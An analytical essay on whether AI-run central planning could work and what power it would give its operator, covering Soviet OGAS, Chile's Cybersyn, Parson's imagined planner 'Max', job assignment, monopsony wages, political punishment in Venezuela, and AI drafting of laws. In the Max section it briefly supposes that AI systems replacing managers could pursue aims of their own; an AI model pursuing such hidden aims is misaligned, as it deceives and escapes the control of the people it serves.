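The Soviet Union had the strongest reason to try computer planning, because it was already planning its economy on paper. According to a hostile foreword to Mises's essay, the Soviet government set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a leading Soviet computer scientist, estimated that the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980 if its methods didn't change.

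That year Glushkov proposed a national network, later known as OGAS. A computing centre in Moscow would connect over telephone lines to as many as 200 centres in other large cities, which would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The terminals would supply current figures on output, stocks and deliveries, so planners wouldn't have to wait for paper reports. Glushkov also wanted the network to handle payments, as a step towards an economy without money. The Times Higher Education review *How Not to Network a Nation* describes the design as multi-tiered and rigidly directed, although Glushkov intended any terminal to be able to contact any other.

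Nobody built the full OGAS network. Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion rubles and promised that the network would save five times that over its first fifteen years. On 1 October 1970 the Soviet leadership refused. The Central Statistical Administration would have run OGAS, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw this as a threat to his ministry. The next Party Congress approved only the expansion of separate local systems. Some liberals had also objected that the network would give the centre too much control.

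An earlier proposal had also failed in 1959, partly because the military didn't want to share information with civilian planners. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how several of these proposals circulated and changed during the 1960s and 1970s. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters covers the attempts made from 1959 to 1989, all of which failed. He contrasts them with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which had well-managed state subsidies.

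OGAS therefore isn't evidence that computer planning fails, because the planners never got to use it. Even with the money, they would have struggled to get enough computers, since a January 1970 census counted only 5,500 working ones in the country, against 62,500 in the United States. The history of OGAS does suggest that officials who control information will fight to keep that control. Anyone building the single system would face the same resistance, which may be good for accountable government.

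### Cybersyn

Chile got further with much less equipment. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over many companies, and in 1971 it asked Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run them. His system, Cybersyn, used a mainframe computer in Santiago and telex machines, which sent typed messages over a network much like the telephone system.

For each factory, engineers chose roughly a dozen measurements, such as output, stocks of raw materials, energy use and the share of workers absent. The factory telexed its figures to the capital, where a program compared each one with its usual range and looked for early signs of change. If something seemed wrong, the factory's managers heard first, and higher officials heard only if the managers hadn't fixed the problem within an agreed time. Beer meant this delay to protect the factory's independence, and it also kept officials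 in the capital from being overwhelmed with detail.

Cybersyn had its main success in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. The network helped by letting people across the country exchange messages quickly, while the sophisticated software contributed little.

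General Pinochet's coup in September 1973 ended Cybersyn while much of it was still a prototype. The New East Digital Archive notes that photographs of its futuristic operations room helped make the project a symbol for people who hope technology will make another economic system possible. Cybersyn offers little evidence about planning, because it set no prices and didn't calculate who should get what. It monitored part of the state-owned sector for a short time, in a country with severe shortages and high inflation.

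### Planning inside companies

Modern advocates can point to large companies, an example that neither Glushkov nor Beer had. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that these companies already plan on the scale of national economies. Walmart's headquarters decides what goes to each store, so the stores don't bid against each other for toothpaste. Phillips and Rozworski contrast this with Sears, an American retailer whose chairman split it into competing divisions and which filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

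Walmart's history undermines the idea that nobody can plan from a distance without local knowledge. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts that Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters in 1987, over what was then the largest private satellite network in the United States. By 1991 its software was writing restocking orders for individual stores. Central managers chose what each store would sell and in what quantities.

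But Walmart plans within a market. When it decides whether to send toothpaste by truck or rail, it can look up the price of diesel and the cost of rail freight, the information Mises thought a socialist state would lack. If its plans are bad, customers go to another shop. A national planner's customers would have no other shop, and it would have no market prices unless it borrowed them from countries that still had markets. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela restated the Austrian objection in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), arguing that people generate the knowledge planners need by trading property they own, so better computers can't replace the trading.

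Evgeny Morozov, who is also on the left, criticises in *Digital Socialism?* (2019) the idea that socialists should use big data to copy what prices do. He would put the infrastructure that collects feedback, which technology companies now mostly control, in public hands and let many groups use it to find and solve problems outside the market. His proposal is much less specific than Cottrell and Cockshott's, so it is hard to say how well it would work, but it would divide up the decisions that the single system brings together.

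### When would central ownership yield more?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes the balance between headquarters and the person on the spot by making local knowledge transferable and by letting the centre handle more of it.

Software can make knowledge transferable by turning documents into searchable records, learning a skilled worker's habits from transcripts or other traces, or finding patterns that no person had noticed. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's headquarters can now get the same information, and probably more of it, from sales data.

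The model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run the cafés. No contract can cover every kind of effort, so people work harder when they expect to keep more of the result. A manager who owns her café can leave the chain and keep the café if she is offered a bad deal, which gives her a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she also has knowledge that can't be passed to headquarters, the model implies that she should own the café. If the knowledge can be passed on, central ownership may do better, because headquarters can coordinate all the cafés.

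For a larger network, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig derive a condition under which central ownership yields more in total:

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

- N is the number of local managers, each with one asset, such as a café.
- K is the number of those assets that headquarters can process.
- λ is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, an extra unit of a manager's effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs her asset together with others. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
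- α measures local autonomy, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager with her own asset could produce without headquarters.

The formula comes from adding up everyone's incentives to invest effort. Under central ownership, only the K assets that headquarters can process get the coordination gain, so the total grows with K times λ. Under local ownership, all N managers share in what they produce with headquarters and can also earn something alone, which brings α into the formula. Central ownership is better if its total is larger.

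Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process only 10 of them, λ has to exceed about 12, which is a huge gain to expect from coordination, but if it can process all 100, λ only has to exceed about 1.2. Better AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can process, so a modest benefit from coordination could be enough to justify central control.

A whole economy is a harder test because the result depends on the ratio of N to K, not on the system's capacity alone. A system that could process 100,000 workplaces could handle far more than any café chain has. But in a country with a million workplaces, λ would again have to exceed about 12.

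The value of λ also becomes doubtful at that scale. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that every asset gets the same gain, whichever other assets headquarters coordinates it with, which they admit is a strong assumption. Coordinating a mill with the bakeries it supplies could save a lot of money, but coordinating it with a hairdresser 300 kilometres away would save almost nothing. If λ is 1 and managers have any autonomy, the condition cannot hold, however large K becomes. It is only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that local ownership is better. But the model supports central control of closely connected businesses more strongly than central control of a country.

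Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge may stay local, such as a waiter's reading of a customer's face, or may concern cases too rare for a machine to have learned from. They expect this advantage of local decision-making to shrink as AI improves. Signals also take time to travel and connections fail, so even in an economy run entirely by AI, a trading program or a drone might have to act before instructions could arrive. Unexpected events could also require separate AI agents to make their own decisions. And people may want a human judge or pilot, and pass laws that require one. The two economists still expect centralization to increase greatly overall, though perhaps not steadily, since local decisions can be especially valuable in turbulent times.

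Their evidence comes from companies and industries. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. The four largest American retailers now have over 40% of sales, up from less than 15% in the 1970s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger and gain market share. In a small trial, Anthropic let one of its language models run a shop, which lost money after some very bad decisions. That model dates from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

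This fits their theory but is a weak test of it. A market with four large competing retailers is still a market, and retailers can grow for other reasons, such as mergers or cheap imports. None of these companies had power over a whole country, either. If the cookie chain made poor decisions about dough, its shops could lose customers to other bakeries.

### Why unlimited computing leaves the manager's secrets intact

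In the café model, people put in less effort if they don't keep enough of the result. Parson (2020), a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows in his thought experiment *Max* that no amount of computing would remove this sort of problem. He imagines an AI called Max that can do any calculation needed to run an economy, and asks what could still go wrong. He assumes that people still choose what to buy, goods are still scarce, many people still work, and, to begin with, firms still exist.

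Parson describes three forms of Max.

| Form | What Max decides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity Max | Each firm's supplies and its output | How managers run the firm from day to day |
| Price Max | The price of everything that firms buy and sell | What firms make, and how |
| Pigovian Max | A tax or subsidy on each sale | The starting price, and everything else |

Quantity Max is closest to Soviet planning, and Parson rejects it. Suppose a mill can grind 100,000 sacks of flour a week, but its manager reports 80,000. Max gives the mill grain for 80,000 sacks and a matching quota, which the manager can easily meet. The plan balances, and the missing 20,000 sacks don't appear as an error, because Max calculated correctly from a false number. If Max raises the quota whenever the mill beats it, the manager learns not to beat it. Economists call this an agency problem: someone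 acting for another person has different aims and knows things that the other doesn't.

Max could give more detailed orders, or install sensors and read the mill's electricity meter. The manager might then cut quality, sell some of the grain on the side or blame a breakdown. Parson argues that such problems remain as long as managers have both discretion and private information, and that without discretion there is little reason to have managers. Replacing them with separate AI systems might not help, since those systems could have aims of their own. If Max abolished firms and directed every worker itself, it would have the same problem with each worker.

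Price Max does better because managers keep some of the profit. A mill that could grind 100,000 sacks earns less if it grinds only 80,000, so the manager has a reason to use its full capacity. Parson also prefers this form for work, since Max could set wages without assigning anyone to a job. But Max needs enough information about costs and what people want to get every price right, and it must stop people from trading at other prices on a black market.

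Parson assumes unlimited computing but not unlimited data, which he calls "the weakest and most troublesome link" in the idea. He is fairly hopeful about production data, because machines and accounting systems already record so much of it and Max could force firms to disclose the records. He admits that skills people can't put into words and reports that depend on honesty are harder. Consumers pose a different problem, because a system can accurately predict that the packer will buy cigarettes without learning whether they make her life better. A planner who claims to know that better than she does threatens her freedom.

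He therefore thinks Pigovian Max is the most promising form. It is named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm people outside a sale and subsidising those that benefit them. Buyers and sellers agree on prices as they do now, and Max adds a tax or a subsidy to each sale. In the flour example, if grinding each sack pollutes a river and does 3 worth of damage, Max adds a tax of 3 per sack. Bakeries then pay 15.33 per sack instead of 13.33, mills keep 12.33, and output falls from about 106,700 sacks to 98,700. Max needs information about the damage to the river, but not about how bakeries and mills react to prices, because they reveal that when they trade.

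The case for central coordination is strongest where markets fail. Markets underprice pollution and let powerful firms overcharge, and governments correct these problems slowly and unevenly. A system that could adjust every sale might correct them much better, and could keep updating its estimates as conditions changed. Parson also suggests that Max could tax away monopolies' excess profits, which would leave firms with little reason to seek a monopoly.

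But Max gets its information from people who know it will adjust the price afterwards. They might bargain less hard, or post a misleading price in the hope of a better adjustment. To catch them, Max would have to estimate some prices itself, which would again require much of the data that the market was supposed to supply. Max also needs a figure for the damage to the river. If the true figure is 1 and Max uses 3, every bakery pays too much and too little bread gets made, and the price of flour would not reveal the mistake. Nobody buys or sells a clean river, so Max has no market price for it, just as Mises's planner had no price for steel that nobody bought or sold.

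## What happens when the same system assigns jobs and sets wages?

A wage is a price, so a system that sets the price of flour could set wages by much the same methods. But unlike flour, the packer can refuse a job, quit it or complain about it. How useful these options are to her depends on what other work she could find and how she would live while looking.

The system could move a worker to a new job in several ways. It could suggest the job and let her ignore the suggestion without penalty. It could make an offer that is costly to refuse. Many governments already stop unemployment benefits for people who turn down suitable work, and a system that also controlled bonuses and credit would have more to take away. Or it could compel her by making it illegal to stay away or leave. In June 1940 the Soviet Union made it a crime to quit a job without permission, punishable by two to four months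 in prison, and it kept the law until 1956. An offer that is costly to refuse can come close to compulsion, since someone with no savings has no real choice if refusing means a fine of a year's pay.

Central matching can also leave workers fairly free to choose. Since 1952, most new American doctors have found their first hospital posts through a national clearing house. Doctors and hospitals rank each other, and the clearing house pairs them by a fixed procedure. The result binds both sides, but doctors list only hospitals where they are willing to work. The large state schemes of the twentieth century started from the state's plan rather than from workers' preferences.

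### Graduate assignment in the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union assigned jobs to graduates for almost sixty years. A 1933 decree required new specialists to work for at least five years wherever the state placed them, and those who failed to turn up broke the law, according to Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job*. The government cut the term to three years in the 1960s.

Grossman (1977) describes how the scheme worked under a later decree, from 1968. Each Soviet republic drew up a distribution plan, which the central planners in Moscow coordinated and approved. Each school then received a plan naming the enterprises that would take its graduates. Moscow left the assignment of individual graduates to a commission at each school, which included the school's director. The planners might know how many engineers a factory wanted, but they were less likely than the school to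 know that one of those engineers had a sick parent.

People used illness, family and connections to get around the commissions. Centropa, an archive of interviews about Jewish family life, has the recollections of a 1952 graduate assigned to the Ministry of Defense Industry and Armament. The graduate's father, who was seriously ill and sat on the municipal party committee, called a party secretary at the ministry. When that failed, he got one deputy minister to call another. In Centropa's *Rita Vilkobrisskaya Biography*, a woman who had had tuberculosis recalls that a commission in 1955 offered her towns in the far north. Her mother came to the institute and persuaded the commission to let her find her own job. Employers then refused her when they saw "Item 5" in her passport, the line that recorded her nationality.

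China's version, known as *fenpei*, guaranteed graduates work but gave them little say over what or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Workers with fixed assignments couldn't lose their jobs, so the country had managed without national unemployment insurance, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. But they couldn't easily leave their jobs either. In *Lessons in Matchmaking*, Hammond (1988) found that many scientists and technicians were in jobs that poorly suited their training or tastes, with few ways to transfer.

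The Chinese scheme faded along with central planning. According to *University Reform in Other Countries*, by Japan's education ministry (MEXT), universities began in the late 1980s to admit some students under contracts with enterprises, outside the state plan. The government later dropped the distinction and let the vast majority of students choose their employers. Zhao dates the end of guaranteed public-sector jobs to 1994, but Times Higher Education's *China loosens state grip on graduate job market* reported in 1996 that the old system still operated at 96% of institutions. Another forty institutions were piloting a system in which students paid fees. Fees probably weakened the case for telling graduates where to work, because students who paid for their own degrees owed the state less.

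The paperwork lasted much longer. Until 2023, graduates needed an employment certificate to move their household registration and personal file, according to Pekingnology's *Historic cancellation signifies State's retreat from private lives & market*. Social benefits depended on that registration, so a graduate who was free to choose a job could still have trouble without the certificate.

Soviet job assignment ended when the country broke up, but Belarus revived it in 1997. Times Higher Education reports that the aim was to fill unpopular jobs, especially for doctors, nurses and teachers in areas contaminated by the Chernobyl disaster. Graduates who leave early must repay the cost of their education, and so must employers who hire them without permission. The scheme assigned 98,000 graduates in 2024, about three-quarters of them to state employers, according to Moladzbel's *They don't ask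 you. They assign you* (2026), an advocacy report opposing it. Refusing costs 6 to 12 months' salary. Even so, 42.5% of graduates in the Brest region didn't keep their first assigned job, though some may have left lawfully.

Proposals to bring back job assignment in Russia date back to 2018, according to CISRus (2025). Respondents in Petrova and Sitnikova's (2025) study of opinions of the idea disliked the terms of three to five years and the difficulty of getting out, but they liked having help with a first contract and not having to find an employer alone.

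AI could probably improve the matching in all these schemes, since a system with full records could compare far more people and jobs than a school commission. It might also detect sooner that a match had gone wrong. But better matching wouldn't give Hammond's scientists a way to leave jobs they thought were wrong for them if the system rated those jobs a good match.

### Why a single wage-setter could pay so little

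Being able to leave also affects pay. If only one warehouse in town hires packers, it can pay them less than if five warehouses compete for them. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and use the same theory for employers who face some competition but not much. An employer that wants to keep as much as possible, and pays everyone the same, will set

wage = worker's product × ε/(1 + ε)

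The worker's product is what an hour of her work adds to the employer's income, and ε (epsilon) measures how readily workers leave when pay falls. If ε is 4, a 1% pay cut makes about 4% of workers leave.

Suppose each packer's product is 20 an hour. With ε at 4, the formula gives a wage of 16. If an employer with 1,000 packers cuts that wage by 1%, it saves 0.16 an hour on each of them, or 160 in total. But about 40 packers leave, and each was bringing in 4 an hour more than she cost, so the employer also loses 160. The employer would gain by cutting a wage above 16 or raising one below it.

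| ε | Wage per hour | What the employer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 13.33 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

A single national wage-setter would face a very low ε. Packers can leave a warehouse that cuts pay and go to another, but if the system cut pay at every warehouse, shop and farm, they could only stop working, work for cash or leave the country. In a 2011 review, the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated the response of employment to such general changes in pay at about 0.25, which would imply a wage of 4. That estimate comes from fairly modest changes in pay and taxes, though, so it is a poor guide to what people would do if their pay fell by 80%. Many couldn't live on 4 an hour and would look harder for alternatives.

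The formula shows how low pay could go if the operator wanted to keep the difference, but an operator with other aims might raise pay. If the warehouses already pay 10 an hour because packers have nowhere else to go, the system could order them to pay 15. The warehouses would still gain 5 an hour from each packer, and the higher wage would attract more packers. This is the best economic argument for setting wages centrally, but it also supports an ordinary minimum wage, which leaves workers free to look for better jobs.

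So far everyone has had the same wage. A system with complete records could instead estimate how readily each person would leave and set their wage accordingly. A young packer with savings and a car might have an ε of 4, and a single mother who can't move away from her child's school might have 0.5. If they filled the same number of boxes, the first could earn 16 and the second 6.67. Parson points out that a system that set individual terms could also pay poorer people more. But he warns that pricing each person's labour could give the system complete control over them, even in matters a free society leaves to the individual.

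### Ride-hailing pay and the EU's new rules

Ride-hailing companies have gone furthest towards setting pay individually. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), by the American law professor Veena Dubal, draws on several years of fieldwork among drivers in California. Dubal defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying people different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and may take account of location, demand and the worker's own behaviour. Drivers told her that working this way felt like gambling. Interviews can show how unpredictable pay affects people, but these couldn't establish what went into the formula because the drivers couldn't see it.

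*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, who had obtained their own records from the company. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing there, which loosened the link between the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Uber's median share of the fare then rose from 25% to 29%. Drivers' average hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation but before costs, fell from about £22 to £19 and became harder to predict. Uber disputed the figures.

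The study's results suggest that a company can take a larger share once drivers can't easily tell what the passenger paid, even where they could switch to a rival app. But the drivers in the study volunteered, so they may not be typical, and other things also changed after 2023. The results also don't show that Uber works out the lowest fare each driver will accept.

The European Union has tried to limit this kind of management. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive presumes that a person working through an app is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, whatever the contract calls the relationship. The platform then has to prove otherwise, as The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. Workers also get the right to information about automated systems and the right to contest significant decisions and have a human review them, according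 to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive also bans platforms from monitoring private conversations, tracking workers off duty, predicting whether they will join a union, and "firing by algorithm". But the directive doesn't set pay rates, so a platform could follow all these rules and still pay very little for a trip.

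EU directives generally need national laws to put them into practice, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to an EUobserver count cited in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch found that Germany hadn't published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's court, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive.

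Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, told EUobserver that the Czech government might use the new law as a "Trojan horse" to weaken protections in other kinds of work. Even where the directive works well, it relies on a court or inspector who can overrule the platform. A worker contesting the single system's decision would need someone outside it to hear her case.

### The price of signing a petition in Venezuela

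A government that controls jobs can punish opponents without arresting them, a danger that both Hayek and the American economist Milton Friedman stressed. Venezuela is one of the few places where economists have been able to measure such punishment.

Over 18 months from late 2002, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez. The third forced a recall election in August 2004, which he won. By then a pro-government legislator had posted the signers' names on his website. In the spring of 2004 the third list became part of a program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user who entered an identity-card number could see the voter's name, birth date and address, whether she had signed the third petition, and whether she took part in several government social programmes. After Chávez's victory,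 copies of the program spread widely through the public sector.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) estimates that signers' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The working paper (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) estimates a 1.5-point fall in employment and explains the method. The four economists matched voters on the government's own list to a national household survey by district, birth date and sex. This gave them a sample of about 146,000 people, which they used to compare signers with non-signers from 1997 to 2006. Before the petitions, signers earned about 9.5% more than non-signers. That lead was stable until 2004 and shrank in 2005, when signers' employment also fell relative to non-signers'.

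The strongest evidence comes from comparing the petitions. People who signed the third one lost about 9% of their earnings relative to non-signers. People who signed only the first or second, whose signatures weren't in Maisanta, had no measurable loss, although their names had been on the website too. They also opposed Chávez, so a general downturn among his critics should have hurt them as well.

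The signers also moved into worse jobs. Their public-sector employment fell by about 10% and their informal employment rose by about 7%. The economists checked whether the occupations and sectors where signers tended to work had done badly in general, and found no sign of this among non-signers in them. In a separate 2008 survey, 24% of people who had changed jobs because of a layoff said they had lost their job over their political opinions. These findings don't show who gave the orders, or how many signers left public jobs because they expected trouble.

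The working paper also estimates the cost to the country. If workers and employers split the benefits of a good match equally, a 5% pay loss for a third of workers implies lost output of about 3.4% of GDP. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends heavily on the assumption of an equal split.

Before the petitions, the Venezuelan state employed only about 17% of workers. Signers who lost public jobs could try private firms or informal work, and many evidently did. If one system assigned every registered job in a country and the packer lost hers for signing a petition, she could work only for an employer who kept her off the books. The system also would not need to send Maisanta to thousands of managers, because it would already have the list.

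### Votes at work in Russia

A government can also use employers to get people to vote. In *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi studied Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011. They surveyed 922 firms in 15 regional capitals, and 24% reported some political activity at work, such as endorsing a party or handing out campaign materials. In a separate national survey, 25% of employees said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted. The share was 37% among federal government employees and 22% in private firms. Only 11% reported pressure over which party to choose.

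The three political scientists also wanted to know how many workers feared for their jobs or pay, since handing out leaflets isn't a threat. People might not admit this fear to a stranger, so the researchers used a list experiment. One randomly chosen group of respondents saw a list of three things that might affect their job security, benefits or income the next year, such as their performance at work. Another group saw the same list plus "Your decision to vote in the 2011 State Duma elections". Respondents said only how many of the things would affect them, not which ones. The first group averaged 1.76 and the second 1.91. The difference of 0.15 suggests that about 15% of respondents thought their decision to vote mattered for their job or income.

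Judging from the reported significance level, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 27%. Some respondents may also have meant that the election would affect their income through the economy, not that their boss would punish them.

The pattern of who gets pressured partly fits the idea that being able to leave a job protects workers. Frye and colleagues found more mobilisation in firms that depend on the state and in firms that give workers benefits besides wages, which in Russia can include housing, child care and health care. A worker who would lose her flat along with her job will find it harder to refuse. But the study found only mixed evidence that pressure depends on how hard it is to find other work.

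Employers do this in other countries too. George Washington University's *Workplace Politics* (2025), a summary of a book on surveys in eight countries, describes political mobilisation at work as common, often coercive and unpopular with many voters. In the United States, Hertel-Fernandez found that one in four employees had received a political message from a boss. An American who dislikes such a message can usually look for another employer.

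In Russia, officials had to bargain with managers, who bore some of the burden in lost time and damaged morale. Many firms didn't take part, or at least didn't report doing so. The operator of a single system that assigned work and set pay would not need managers' help.

### Xinjiang's police platform and labour transfers

Xinjiang has both population-wide surveillance and state-assigned work. A police platform, IJOP, flags people for investigation, and state programmes move Uyghurs and other minorities into factory and farm work. *Uyghurs for Sale* (2020), by Vicky Xiuzhong Xu and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimated that these programmes sent more than 80,000 Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China between 2017 and 2019. It also concluded that refusing was extremely difficult, partly because people feared detention. The Chinese government denies using forced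 labour and describes the transfers as voluntary poverty relief.

The published evidence doesn't appear to show that IJOP chooses the workers. Xu and colleagues describe a separate database, run by the regional labour department, that holds workers' medical, ideological and employment details. There is also no clear public evidence that labour officials use the police files when they assign jobs.

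The better-supported link is indirect. IJOP helps the police decide whom to detain, and the risk of detention can make it dangerous to turn down a job, even if the two databases never exchange records.

### Would a guaranteed income remove the threat?

If the packer could live without working, a threat to her job would matter much less. Parson makes a version of this argument about Max, his imagined AI that runs the economy. He assumes that the economy needs far fewer workers than today, so wages can no longer be the main way of distributing income, and people without jobs need some other acceptable system to provide for them. Once unemployment is bearable, employers can't use the fear of it to make people accept miserable work, so they have to make jobs attractive.

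Under the monopsony formula, a packer who can afford to quit would also earn more. She is more likely to leave when her pay falls, so her ε is higher. If it rose from 0.5 to 4, her wage would rise from 6.67 to 16. Being able to quit would also let her sign a petition without risking the money she needs for rent.

Parson doesn't think this would make work fully free. Firms would still tell people to do things they would rather not do, and dismiss some of them. But he expects the stakes to be much lower. He also provisionally proposes that Pigovian Max, the form that adds taxes and subsidies to sales, should leave wages to bargaining between workers and employers. The system would then not interfere with the packer's pay, as long as both sides had full information and her employment caused no direct harm to others.

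But his argument takes the income for granted. He asks whether everyone would get the same amount and whether Max would help to decide it, but sets these questions aside. He also calls a universal basic income an inadequate response to job losses from AI, but doesn't argue the point in that paper. If the single system paid the income, the operator could threaten to cut off people without jobs as well as workers.

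Politicians can cut even a popular payment. Alaska has paid most residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, which cut each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the dividend needed a yearly appropriation like other spending. Still, Walker had to make the cut openly and apply it to everyone, opponents could challenge it in court, and the dividend became a major issue in the next election for governor.

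A decision to stop one person's income would be easier to hide. The system could report a mismatch in her address or put her payment under review for six months, and she might never learn that the petition was the reason. Maisanta already showed a person's signature and her social programmes on the same screen. The packer would be protected only if the income came from a body the operator couldn't command, through a payment network the operator couldn't switch off.

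## Could an AI system change the law, and who would then be the legislator?

The Venezuelans who signed the recall petitions had broken no law, and officials could punish them without changing the law. The packer hasn't broken a law either, but the single system could change the law before it punished her. On Monday night it could add "conduct that disrupts a workplace" to the grounds for dismissal, and on Tuesday it could lawfully dismiss her.

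No government is known to have given an AI system the power to change the law. Several use AI in lawmaking, and some of these uses take far more authority from lawmakers than others.

| Use | What the AI does | What the legislature still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Groups public comments and amendments | Everything, but partly from the AI's summary |
| Drafting | Writes the text of a bill or regulation | Whether to pass it |
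| Coding | Turns the text into software that applies it | The text, though not always what the software does |
| Adjusting | Sets rates and thresholds under a statute | A formula, or only an aim |
| Enacting | Passes and repeals rules | Nothing, unless it can take the power back |

A legislature that votes on an AI's draft still decides what the law will be, at least if its members read the draft. When an AI adjusts a law already in force, who decides depends on how much the statute leaves open. The software only does arithmetic if the statute raises a benefit each April by the rate of inflation, but it decides the amount if the statute tells it to set the benefit at "an adequate level".

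### Sorting what the public wrote

Governments often ask for comments before they change the law, and British officials have an AI tool called Consult that sorts the responses. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government says this helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales.

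The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison overstates Consult's advantage because Consult had two chances to find a match. F1 scores, which measure agreement from 0 to 1, give a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, slightly higher than the 0.74 they scored against each other. But 22 hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds each, so the experts probably reread only a small share of them. The review team did read the responses from stakeholders by hand.

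Consult affects what ministers think the public wants, though it doesn't decide anything. If 3,000 people complain about their bills and one engineer explains why a new pipe standard would fail in frost, Consult could easily lose the engineer's point in a theme about costs.

People can also flood a public consultation with comments. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Language models make this easier because they can make every fake comment different. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) points out that each comment can be harmless and truthful while the total overwhelms officials. If officials use AI to filter the comments, its errors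 affect whose views they see.

Ukraine is testing a tool that analyses government decisions. According to 24tv.ua's *Як штучний інтелект допомагає владі та які наслідки це матиме для держави?*, it produces a table showing whether the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular business would gain from each act, and whether the effect on citizens would be good or bad. The digital ministry says the results aren't fully reliable yet. It plans to give the prime minister and the speaker of parliament such a brief on every bill, but hasn't yet done so.

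### Drafting

An AI has already written a law. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed the bill unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had written it, the Associated Press reported. The councillors were still the legislators, because they could read the bill and vote against it.

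The US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations on a much larger scale, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Congress leaves most of the detail of transport safety to the department, whose regulations cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing them. "We want good enough," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, according to meeting notes. He said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

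One staff member recalled that the document Gemini produced in the demonstration looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. A staff member also told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Mike Horton, the department's former acting AI chief, compared the plan to giving the work to a high-school intern.

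Faster drafting moves the bottleneck to the people who check the drafts. US agencies have typically issued around 3,000 final rules a year. Ten officials who each produced a draft every 20 minutes would produce that many in two and a half weeks. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

American law has a check on careless rules. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons, and a court can strike down a rule it finds "arbitrary and capricious". Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that AI drafting could leave rules open to challenge on that ground (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). But somebody has to notice the error and sue, and the rule may apply in the meantime.

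The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan for using AI in lawmaking. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office on 14 April 2025 (Al Khawaldeh, 2025, *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws*). The office's AI would track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy and suggest changes (Middle East AI News, *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*). A later white paper describes a "digital twin" that would simulate the effects of legislation, according to HiDubai Focus.

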